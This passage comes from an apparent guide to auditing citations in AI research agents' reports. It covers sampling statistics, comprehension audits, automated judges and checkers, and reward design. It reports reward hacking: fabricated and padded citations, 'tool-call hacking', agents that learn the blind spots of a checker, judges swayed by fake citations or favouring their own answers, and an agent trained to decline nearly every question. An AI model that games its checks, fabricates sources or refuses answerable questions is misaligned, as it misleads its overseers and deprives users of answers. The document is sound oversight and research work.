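Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. With 300 checks and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, checking 30 pairs from each of 10 reports is equivalent to about 77 independent checks, while checking three pairs from each of 100 reports is equivalent to 250. If 80% of citations are good, the first plan estimates that percentage to within about nine points and the second to within about five.

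A pooled estimate describes the agent's overall record, not any single report. An agent with 95% good citations can still produce an occasional report in which half are bad. But the pool is the best source for the prior probability used to calculate the predictive value of a pass. If thorough audits found that 80% of an agent's earlier reports were reliable, ten clean checks on the next report raise the probability that it is reliable from 80% to 87%, as in the table above. A new model, a changed prompt or a different kind of question can make the old reports a poor guide, so the overseer should start a new pool after any such change.

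### Sampling people's understanding

The same arithmetic applies to sampling things other than citations. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether the staff of AI companies understand the work that AI systems do for them. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the staff responsible for it in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. Those staff could use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

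Under the plan, auditors select some work because of warning signs, such as little evidence that anyone reviewed the code, some to cover every part of the organisation, and some at random. If they find good evidence of understanding while preparing, they can usually cancel the meeting and write a short report instead. They can't cancel it for work selected at random or for coverage, because dropping the cases that look fine would bias the statistics.

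To set the budget, Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of audits would fail, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or under 1%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest budget for three months. They are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, so they don't need to find every failure, and one is enough to prompt closer scrutiny. If the real rate is 5%, the auditors would need 90 meetings for the same assurance, and the paper recommends relying more on warning signs instead.

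If all 17 audits pass, the failure rate is below about 16% with 95% confidence. That would rule out a collapse in understanding, but up to about one in six pieces of work could still have nobody who understands them. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Several pieces of work from one overstretched team may fail together, as with citations from the same report, and 17 audits would then provide less evidence than 17 independent ones.

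The proposal follows the order of a sound citation audit. The company commits in advance to the grades and their consequences. A failure pauses any release that depends on the work until the contributors correct it. Contributors learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which happens too soon for them to study. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed, so nobody gains by being unavailable. The results list random audits separately from those prompted by warning signs, because only the random ones can show whether understanding is declining across the company.

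Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rubrics as immature. But an institution that relies on AI-written reports could borrow the idea with little effort. It could pick a few reports at random and ask whoever approved each one to explain, without assistance, what its main sources found and why they support the conclusion. This would help distinguish an approver who had read the council's evaluation of Eastmere's buses, and so knew that it counted cars only on weekday mornings, from one who had just looked at the length of the source list.

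## What automated checkers can take over

A person who spends five minutes on each claim-citation pair can check twelve in an hour. A program can check every pair in every report, so an overseer will want to automate as much of the checking as possible.

How much of an audit people can hand over to a program depends on what the program reads. An automated judge reads the whole report and scores it, much as a preference rater would. An automated checker opens each cited source and decides whether it supports the claim. Only the checker can discover, for example, that a council's traffic count covered only weekday mornings. The judge, like a hurried reader, sees only a confident sentence followed by three citations, so the source list itself may influence the score.

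### Whether references impress automated judges

Early experiments suggested that fabricated citations can sway language models acting as judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which such citations made the models' judgments less accurate. Ye and colleagues then ran a similar test in which six models chose the better of two answers, then chose again after GPT-4 had inserted an invented citation into one of them.

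| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Same verdict after a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. Allowing for this noise, the fake citation changed about 24% of ChatGPT's verdicts but only about 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's. These figures include changes in favor of either answer. Invented web links changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations, which is mildly reassuring because research agents mostly cite links.

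Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They tried to raise a small model's score on a popular benchmark by adding references to its answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Adding a general reading list to the end of each answer cut the score by 49%. Spreading five to seven references through the answer, chosen to suit the question, cut it by 48%. The judge's responses often described the references as unnecessary. In a separate test with the same judge, making one important fact false in each of another model's answers cut the score by only 13%. With this judge, padding answers with references seems to have lowered scores far more than a serious factual error did.

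The two results are compatible. Ye and colleagues added one citation to an answer, while Feuer and colleagues added several, often to practical answers where a bibliography looks out of place, such as a reply to a request for help building a chatbot. A judge that penalises a bibliography in a chatbot tutorial may not penalise one in a research report, where bibliographies are normal.

More recent work finds that a plausible citation makes little difference to judges' scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert academic-style citations into answers to 4,500 benchmark questions, and judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose by an average of 0.02 points. The effect ranged from +0.21 on medical research questions to −0.16 on puzzles about social situations. GPT-4.1's scores also rose by 0.02 on average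 across five favourable cues, which included citations and a note saying the answer had been carefully revised. Unfavourable cues had larger effects than favourable ones on all seven judges.

These experiments used short answers, however, and none compared a judge's scores for the same long report with ten sources and with fifty. An overseer who uses an automated judge can test it by replacing a report's sources with the same number of irrelevant ones. If the score stays the same, it does not depend on whether the sources are relevant.

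Reading the judge's explanation is a poorer test. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries with labels or impressive but meaningless badges. These shifted the judges' explanations as well as their rankings. Judges were much more stable when they had to write notes on each summary, quoting the source document, and then score it from those notes without changing them. This procedure should help with research reports too, but only if the judge has the sources to quote from, which makes it more like a checker.

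### What can go wrong when a program opens the sources

A checker extracts the claims, fetches the sources, locates the relevant passages and classifies each pair. Mistakes can enter at every step.

Onweller and colleagues extract claims with an ordinary parser, which recognises numbered references, footnotes and links and expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations. Other systems use a language model, including the one in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Luo, Gong and colleagues reviewed 500 of the extracted claims by hand and found that the boundaries were correct for 96% and the type of claim for 91%. Every claim kept its intended meaning.

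Claims can still lose their context when a program splits a report into sentences. For example, a checker can't verify "It fell by a further 3% the next year" without the text that identifies what fell. Giving the checker the surrounding paragraph along with the claim solves most such cases.

**Fetching the source.** Onweller and colleagues' program gives a link a score of zero if the page is missing, times out or blocks access. A real article behind a paywall therefore gets the same score as an invented address. Pages also change, so if the council revises its evaluation after the agent reads it, the checker may fail a good citation or pass a bad one. The agent can prevent this by saving a copy of each page it reads at the time.

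If the page doesn't load, the checker has to find out whether the work exists, which is difficult. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its automated lookup agreed with human graders on only 46% of a sample. The lookup couldn't tell an invented work from a real one missing from its databases, so the researchers sent the 31,980 citations it had labeled fabricated or unverifiable to a language model with web search. They accepted the citations the lookup had labeled real without rechecking them, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on this collection.

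*CiteAudit* (2026) uses stricter rules. The title has to match word for word, apart from punctuation and similar details, and an entry in another paper's bibliography isn't enough to show that a work exists. The second rule is sensible because invented references now also appear in published papers.

**Locating the passage.** To save money, a checker may read only the beginning of a source. Onweller and colleagues' test of relevance used the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. A checker with that limit would miss the figure on page 14 of the Eastmere evaluation. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that cutting sources short can make the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. They search the whole text, one section at a time, and count support wherever it appears.

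**Classifying the pair.** Overstated claims are the hardest errors to recognise. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 198 passages, each paired with a claim it supports and a version of that claim that goes slightly too far. In one passage, men "may have been" more susceptible to a plague, while the overstated claim is that they were. Another passage reports a trial in children, while the overstated claim covers patients in general.

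GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models scored both versions. When the prompt asked only whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to give the justified version the higher score 47.2% of the time. When it asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage warranted, they failed 24.5% of the time. Listing the ways a claim can go too far made no further difference, and a prompt with irrelevant criteria did no better than the original, with a failure rate of 50.9%.

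The researchers chose difficult passages and counted ties as failures, so these aren't error rates for ordinary citations. A model that called both versions fully supported failed, even though it was right about one of them. Still, a better prompt takes almost no effort, and you can also use it to ask the checker to note what the passage does support, as a human grader should.

### Checking the source itself

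A claim can pass all four steps and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Goo and colleagues applied their checker to 843 medical research questions and confirmed that it doesn't detect this. Its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the studies answered yes or no (a kappa of 0.02). The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

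Models can help with one part of this, noticing that a source is out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited technical standards for the internet, some of which newer standards had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standards. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of the record's entries. The deletions affected 24 outdated citations, and the table shows how many of these each model caught.

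| Model | Texts alone | Texts plus the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models had all the evidence they needed, but they mostly followed a record that listed the old standard as still in force. Warning them that the record was incomplete let every model except Gemma catch most of the errors it had missed because of the record, but the warning also led to some false alarms. A research agent's own notes could mislead a checker in the same way. Giving the checker the claim and the source without the agent's explanation of how they fit together is safer, as is at least labelling that explanation as unverified.

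### Agreement with human graders

Goo and colleagues compared five checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages:

| Checker | Good citations it passed | Bad citations it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

None of these checkers could replace a human grader. AttrScore-3B missed almost half of the bad citations, and the others rejected at least half of the good ones. GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose models, dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

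The checkers differed more in strictness than in skill. The three that produce a continuous score ranked a good citation above a bad one 87–90% of the time. AttrScore-3B, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, did about as well as GPT-4o. A checker's instructions can also make it stricter. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests a checker for legal documents, instructs the model that a citation with ambiguous or indirect support is generally not on point.

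When the researchers ran all five checkers on the same AI answers, the share of citations found to be unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. The checkers mostly passed the same citations, but when one checker flagged a set of citations, another passed 60–80% of them. Published failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same checker with the same settings. A developer could also lower its reported failure rate by switching to a more lenient checker.

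Luo and colleagues report much better agreement, but on only part of the problem. Their program checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 investment memos against the companies' official filings and found that the filings contradicted 1,063 of them. People reviewed 200 of these refutations and confirmed 188, or 94%.

This shows that the program is usually right when it reports an error, but not how many errors it missed. The researchers also reviewed a sample of claims that the program had marked as verified, but their November 2026 draft has placeholders where the results should be. Those results matter because the program marked about 33,900 claims as verified. If the filings contradicted just 3% of those, the true number of errors would be about twice what the program found.

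Checking every claim still has a clear advantage over having a person check a small sample. Between 37% and 41% of the memos, depending on the system that wrote them, contained at least one refuted claim, and often only one. If a 50-claim memo contains one error, a person who checks ten random claims has a 20% chance of finding it.

### Combining machine and human grades

An overseer can let a checker grade every pair and have people grade a random sample to measure how far off it is. Suppose a hospital has 200 reports from one agent, each with 100 claim-citation pairs. The checker flags 2,400 of the 20,000 pairs, or 12%. A person then grades one randomly chosen pair from each report without seeing the checker's verdict:

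| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 162 | 14 |
| Checker flags | 6 | 18 |

The checker missed 14 bad citations and wrongly flagged 6 good ones, so the human failure rate is (14 − 6) ÷ 200, or 4 percentage points, higher than the checker's. Counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0:

estimated failure rate = checker's rate on all pairs + average (human grade − checker's grade) in the sample

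This gives 12% + 4% = 16%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the checker is, if the sample is random and the human grades are right. The person shouldn't see the checker's verdict before grading because it could sway them, as it sometimes swayed Huang and colleagues' experts.

In this example, the human grades alone also give 16% (32 failures in 200), but the checker narrows the 95% margin of error from about 5.1 percentage points to 4.3. Without the checker, the person would have to grade about 70 more pairs to get the same precision, which would take six hours. If the person and the checker disagreed on more than about 14% of the sample, instead of 10%, this correction would make the estimate less precise than using the human grades alone. The overseer could then give the checker's grades less weight, as in the method for financial audits described in the previous section.

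The sample has to include pairs that the checker passed, because the bad citations it missed make up 7% of all pairs. An overseer who reviewed only the flagged pairs, which are 12% of the total, would find three-quarters of them bad and might put the failure rate at 9% instead of 16%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another method uses error rates measured in advance. Sensitivity is the share of bad citations that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of good citations that it passes. The checker flags some bad citations correctly and some good ones by mistake:

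share flagged = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the hospital's sample, sensitivity is 18 ÷ 32, or 56%, and specificity is 162 ÷ 168, or 96.4%. The formula gives (0.12 + 0.964 − 1) ÷ (0.56 + 0.964 − 1), which is again 16%. The hospital could apply these two rates to the agent's next batch of reports without new human grading, as long as the checker kept making mistakes at the same rates.

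Using rates from someone else's test is much riskier. If the hospital had relied on a benchmark's figures for the checker, 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, it would have estimated a failure rate of 9% instead of 16%.

Goo and colleagues' results contain a more extreme case. On the human-labelled pairs, the strictest checker passed only 25% of good citations. On the AI systems' answers, it flagged at most about 18% of all citations, which would be impossible if it were still rejecting three-quarters of the good ones. Putting 18% into the formula with the benchmark rates gives a failure rate of about −260%, so the checker must have behaved very differently on the two sets of text. An overseer should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on reports like the ones being checked, and measure them again when the agent or the subject changes.

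### Using flags to guide human checking

An estimate for 200 reports doesn't show which citations in a particular report are bad. To find those, a person can check the flagged pairs. In the hospital's example, the average report has 12 flagged pairs, which take an hour to check. Nine of them are bad, but this check misses seven more bad pairs among the 88 that the checker passed.

Goo and colleagues' method lets an overseer choose what share of bad citations to catch. The overseer collects citations that people have graded as bad, runs the checker on them, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the overseer flags any new citation that scores at or below the 90th. If new bad citations are like the old ones, each has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. On answers from two scientific research systems, a 90% target meant flagging only about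 3% of one system's citations and 6% of the other's.

But the researchers set that threshold using bad citations that were easy to recognise, because they paired claims with other passages from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, which were harder to tell from good ones. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the promised rate, but gives people more flagged citations to review.

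Programs can also suggest a better source for a flagged claim. In Goo and colleagues' test, a simple search for matching words ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. This kind of search can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, so the checker also has to check the claim against the new passage. For most of the claims that the checker rightly flagged in the AI systems' answers, none of the available passages supported the claim. When that happens, the agent should withdraw or narrow the claim instead of looking for another citation.

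### When the writer and the checker are similar models

A checker is least useful when it misreads sources the same way as the agent that wrote the report. If a model overlooks the words "weekday-morning" when writing about Eastmere, a second copy may overlook them too when checking the claim.

Models can also favour their own work. Ye and colleagues compared the score each of six judges gave its own answers with the score other models gave them. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 out of 10, against 6.58 from the others, and Claude 3.5 gave itself 7.04, against 6.55. For three judges the gap was about 0.1 points, and ChatGPT scored itself lower than the others did. The researchers recommend using separate models to write and to judge. Their experiment is a reason for caution, but it measured general scores for older models, not how often a current checker would pass its own bad citations.

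Shared errors become a bigger problem when the agent revises its draft until the checker flags nothing. Suppose the hospital's agent corrects every citation the checker flags. The share of pairs flagged drops from 12% to zero, but the bad pairs the checker missed, 7% of the total, remain. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity now gives a negative number, because the checker's sensitivity to the remaining errors is zero. A random sample checked by humans still works, because it would correct the estimate by about 7 points on average.

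Using a second checker from a different developer may help, though models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The hospital can test this with the 200 pairs it has already graded. It would run the second checker on the 32 bad citations and count how many it catches of the 14 the first one missed. If it catches ten, running both is worthwhile, as long as the second doesn't flag too many good citations. If it catches only one, the two checkers are making nearly the same mistakes, so their agreement that a citation is good adds little to the first one's result.

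## How to keep training from rewarding source count

If raters prefer longer source lists and nobody checks the sources, an agent can learn in training to pad every report with extra sources, even if nobody intends it to.

### From a rater's choice to an agent's habit

Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. Developers then train a preference model to score answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent writes many reports and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A preference model that is given only the report can't check whether a source supports a claim. If raters liked long lists, the model will probably give higher scores for irrelevant sources too.

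Even a weak preference can have a strong effect. Several of the agents in this section learn by a method called GRPO, in which the agent writes a group of reports on the same question. Training pushes it towards or away from each report in proportion to the report's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose eight reports are equally good, and the preference model adds 0.01 points for every ten sources. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes training reinforce the report with the longest list as strongly as if the model had added a whole point for every ten sources. Differences in quality between the reports would weaken this effect.

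The Search Arena votes, which tended to favor answers with more citations, are the kind of data that could start this process. In a conference presentation, Miroyan and colleagues list training among the uses of their data and give the open model Olmo 3 as an example. That data includes users' questions as well as votes, so this doesn't show that anyone has trained a preference model on the votes. In *DR Tulu*, for instance, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used questions from Search Arena to train an open research agent but designed their own rewards.

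### Does training cause fabricated citations?

An agent can also lengthen its list by inventing sources. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators, although nobody had trained them to. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study by Zain Naboulsi, describes this as the closest earlier result and examines whether fabricated citations have a similar origin. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

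Naboulsi registered the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions, split evenly between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each subject, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no real work as an answer. Twelve open-weight models answered from memory. They came from three model families, each saved at four stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three successive stages of post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Naboulsi later added three more models.

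The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Plain question | Question asking for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Original 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| All 4 base models | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| All 11 post-trained models | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models, relative to base models, by 47.8 points in the original twelve and 41.5 in all fifteen. The figure for the original twelve was 33.5 under the preregistered scoring rules, and rose to 47.8 after Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 citations that those rules had accepted as real. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less when asked for a long answer, with no mention of sources, than when asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

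The low fabrication rates for base models are not a sign of honesty, because one cited anything in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final post-trained version. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model added later, cited heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the question asked for sources.

Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. It was trained on model-written answers, apparently labelled by whether a post-trained model had written them, so the Search Arena votes are better evidence of what people like.

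When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference for the post-trained answer fell to 51.6%, and Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards citation count. That explains most of the 86% preference. But this comparison was not part of the registered plan, and 856 of its 904 pairs were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs, so plausible-looking details may matter too.

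The results did not support one of Naboulsi's registered predictions, that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 5% to 57%, but not significantly more than for well-known works. The study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

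The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise in fabrication to preference training. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, when the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after preference training. The examples could still teach the model to cite heavily if the people or models that wrote them did so.

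Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better, and a model that can't look up sources will invent them if it obeys a request for some, whatever its reward. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because a language model judged most of the citations, and when a person checked 60 it had called fabricated, only 48 were. The study is weak evidence of how often today's research agents fabricate citations, since those agents can search.

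### An experiment that varies the reward

To find out whether the reward causes fabrication, a developer could start from three copies of one model and train them on the same questions with different rewards:

- a quality score that ignores citations
- the same score plus a small bonus for every citation, real or not
- the same score plus an equal bonus for every claim that its source supports

If instruction-following fully explains the fabrication, the first two copies should fabricate equally often, provided they are equally good at following other instructions. If the second fabricates more than the first, and a larger bonus widens the gap, the reward is a cause. The third copy would show whether checking support removes the problem. The developer should repeat each run several times and test the models with and without web search. Shao and colleagues' final run, on a small model, took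 27,000 GPU hours, so nine runs of that length would take 243,000. Shorter runs might be enough.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between search agents trained on puzzles that require finding several hidden people, places or works. One agent earned a reward only for the right final answer. Another also earned credit for each puzzle step that its cited pages supported. The table gives averages on test questions that all the agents solved, which had about ten steps each.

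| Agent | Pages cited | Steps identified | Steps supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Rewarded for the answer | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Rewarded for the answer and supported steps | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

The share of identified steps that were supported fell from 78% to 71% when only the answer was rewarded, but rose from 78% to 80% with the combined reward. The researchers did not measure fabrication, and differences this small could vary between runs. But the agents had the same starting point and trained on the same questions, so this is more direct evidence that rewards affect citations than a comparison of finished models would be.

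### Paying for supported claims

In Zhang, Lv and colleagues' method, the puzzle fixes the list of steps before training, so an agent can't increase its reward by making extra claims. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing huge numbers of them. Below that limit, citing an irrelevant page doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

A step earns credit only if it also connects to the final answer through other supported steps. When the researchers removed this rule, the agent learned to find entities that fitted single steps but had nothing to do with the answer. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving credit for supported steps even when the final answer was wrong lowered accuracy more, to 13.3%.

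An ordinary research question has no fixed list of steps, so Shao and colleagues grade the claims in the report itself. A claim's support score, *r*, is 1 if its sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Its relevance score, *p*, is 1 or 0. Then:

claim score = 2*rp* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that match a retrieved source

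*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. Under this formula, an agent gains nothing by adding a second source to a claim that already has full support, a clear improvement on counting sources. But it probably loses nothing either, because the judge reads all of a claim's sources together. If one source supports the Eastmere claim about free buses, the agent may not be penalized for adding four irrelevant ones. Grading each claim-citation pair separately would fix this.

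The formula also rewards filler. A claim that needs no source scores 1, so a report with ten claims that need sources, five of them supported, can raise its average claim score from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding ten obvious statements. If all of a report's claims need sources, it gets a reward of 0 without citations, but 0.4 with citations that all match retrieved sources and support none of the claims. A developer could avoid this by making real citations a condition for any reward instead of rewarding them directly.

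Shao and colleagues expect agents to find tricks that a fixed formula misses. During training, a language model compares the agent's reports and writes new grading criteria, including penalties for bad habits it finds in them. Their example is an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate.

### Penalising bad citations without silencing the agent

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, subtract points for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise cite every document it retrieves. But covering the necessary evidence counts three times as much as avoiding irrelevant citations, so an agent may still benefit from citing a document it is unsure about.

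*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, penalises "citation stuffing" when the ratio of citations to sources exceeds 3.5. If a source here means an entry in the reference list, this rule penalises an agent that cites ten papers 40 times in total but not an agent that cites 40 papers once each.

Badly designed incentives can also teach an agent to say too little. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave a small search agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining to answer. When they trained it from scratch, it ended up declining 99.9% of questions, which was easier than searching and always earned a small reward.

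Agents that had first learned from examples did not collapse like this, but they still became too cautious. With no reward for declining, 56% of attempted answers were right. Rewards between 0.2 and 0.8 raised this to between 65% and 75%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55% to between 43% and 49%. Adjusting the reward to how well the model could already answer each question worked better. With this method, 66% of attempted answers were right, and the agent still answered 53% of all questions correctly.

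A research agent that is heavily penalized for claims that fail a check could drop every claim that might fail, including the conflicting evidence a reader most needs. The reward must therefore also credit the agent for covering the necessary facts.

### Taking source count out of the preference model

A developer who keeps the preference model can try to stop it from scoring answers higher for long source lists. One way is to add the citation count as a separate term during training, as Miroyan and colleagues did in their analysis of votes, and then drop that term when using the model's score as the reward. But the model still processes the whole answer, so its score can still come to depend on the number of citations. Training only on pairs with equal citation counts would remove that signal, but would also discard the other comparisons.

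*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that could work better. It finds superficial features that raise a preference model's scores, rewrites the worse answer in a pair to include one of them, and retrains the model to still score the better answer higher. For source count, the rewrite would add irrelevant citations to the worse answer. But if extra citations always appear in the losing answer, the model might learn to penalize all citations. To prevent this, the developer could include pairs in which the better answer also gains citations that support its claims.

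Another option is to correct the preference model's scores after training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for features such as length and the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. Citation count would be as easy to measure. These corrections can stop the model from rewarding padding, but it still doesn't open the sources, so they can't make it reward reports whose sources support their claims.

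### Rewarding the use of evidence

An agent can also search for sources and then ignore them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. When they trained a standard research agent with more search tools available, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages.

One search agent has to state after every search whether the results helped, and cite the ones that did. Its reward is the average of three parts, including one that checks that these statements are consistent and the cited results exist, and one that scores the final answer. Early in training, the final-answer score depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and later mostly on whether the answer is right.

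The second part tests whether the agent responds to what a source contains. Suppose the agent gives a 90% probability that the council's evaluation is helpful. The training program replaces the evaluation's text with something unrelated, and the agent estimates the probability again. The reward is 0.7 if the probability falls to 20% and zero if it stays at 90%. For a search the agent rated unhelpful, the program inserts relevant-looking text and rewards a rise in the probability instead.

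A language model scored the Proof-of-Use agent above every other system tested on all seven sets of questions. On one set it scored 78.0, and the next best system scored 67.4. In another test, the researchers replaced the search results with the single word "content". The standard agent carried on as if it had found what it needed, while the Proof-of-Use agent reported that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool.

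Ma and colleagues report no figures for citation accuracy, and their test is better at detecting whether a source is relevant than whether it supports a claim. The inserted text doesn't have to be true, and the agent earns a reward for finding it helpful. An agent could earn the full reward for noticing that a document is about traffic in Eastmere and still miss that it covers only weekday mornings. A stricter test would change that one detail in the source and reward the agent only if its claim changed to match.

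### Random audits as a deterrent

People can't check every citation in training, but random checks can deter bad ones if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a bad citation adds *g* to a report's reward. The report has *n* citations, people check *k* of them at random, and they recognise a bad one with probability *d* when they check it. They then catch any particular bad citation with probability *kd*/*n*. If each one they catch costs a penalty *P*:

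average effect of a bad citation on the reward = *g* − *P* × *kd* ÷ *n*

Adding an unsupported citation lowers the agent's expected reward only if the penalty *P* is greater than *gn* ÷ (*kd*), where *g* is the gain from adding it, *n* is the number of citations in the report, *k* is the number checked, and *d* is the chance that a check detects the problem. If people check 10 of 100 citations and *d* is 0.9, the chance of catching the unsupported citation is 9%, so the penalty must exceed about 11 times the gain. If the agent pads the report to 200 citations and people still check 10, the penalty must exceed about 22 times the gain. The overseer should therefore check a fixed share of the citations or raise the penalty in proportion to the length of the list.

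Graders will also reject each good citation they check with probability *e*. At the smallest penalty that deters, a good citation loses *g* × *e* ÷ *d* on average, however many citations graders check. With *e* at 5%, that is about 6% of *g*. So an overseer can check fewer citations and raise the penalty without reducing the average value of a good citation.

Checking only a sample of citations makes the reward noisier. If 10 of 100 citations are checked and the penalty is twice the minimum, a bad citation lowers the reward by *g* on average. But most reports with one bad citation avoid the penalty, while a few lose about 22 times that average. It would take about 160 such reports to distinguish the average loss from chance, even if nothing else about them varied.

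Standardising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose eight reports are equally good, but four contain one bad citation each, which raises their reward if the audit misses it. If the audit has a 9% chance of catching each one, it misses all four 69% of the time. Those four reports then have an advantage of +1, and the other four have −1. If the audit catches one, even a very large penalty can't push that report's advantage below about −2.6, and the other seven, including three with bad citations, all end up at about +0.4. On average, the reports with bad citations still have a higher advantage than those without.

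A developer can avoid this by subtracting the penalty after standardising the rewards, or by not dividing by the standard deviation. The problem also shrinks when the differences in quality between reports are much larger than the gain from a bad citation.

An automated checker can check every citation, so *k* equals *n*. The checker in the previous section's hospital example caught 56% of bad citations, and at that rate a penalty of only 1.8 times the gain would be enough. But 56% is an average over many kinds of error. For a kind the checker never detects, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough to offset the gain.

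### When the agent learns what the checker misses

Training against a checker, like revising a draft until it passes, leaves the errors the checker misses, and these may then become more common. The overseer has to keep testing the checker as the agent changes. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) explain in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* why an obvious way to do this can go wrong.

Suppose a report succeeds only if its citations hold up and it is complete. The overseer tests the citation checker on fresh reports by measuring its AUC, the probability that it scores a successful report above a failed one. Write *q* for the share of failed reports whose citations all hold up, so that their only fault is being incomplete. Then:

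AUC = (1 − *q*) × *A*own + *q* × *A*cross

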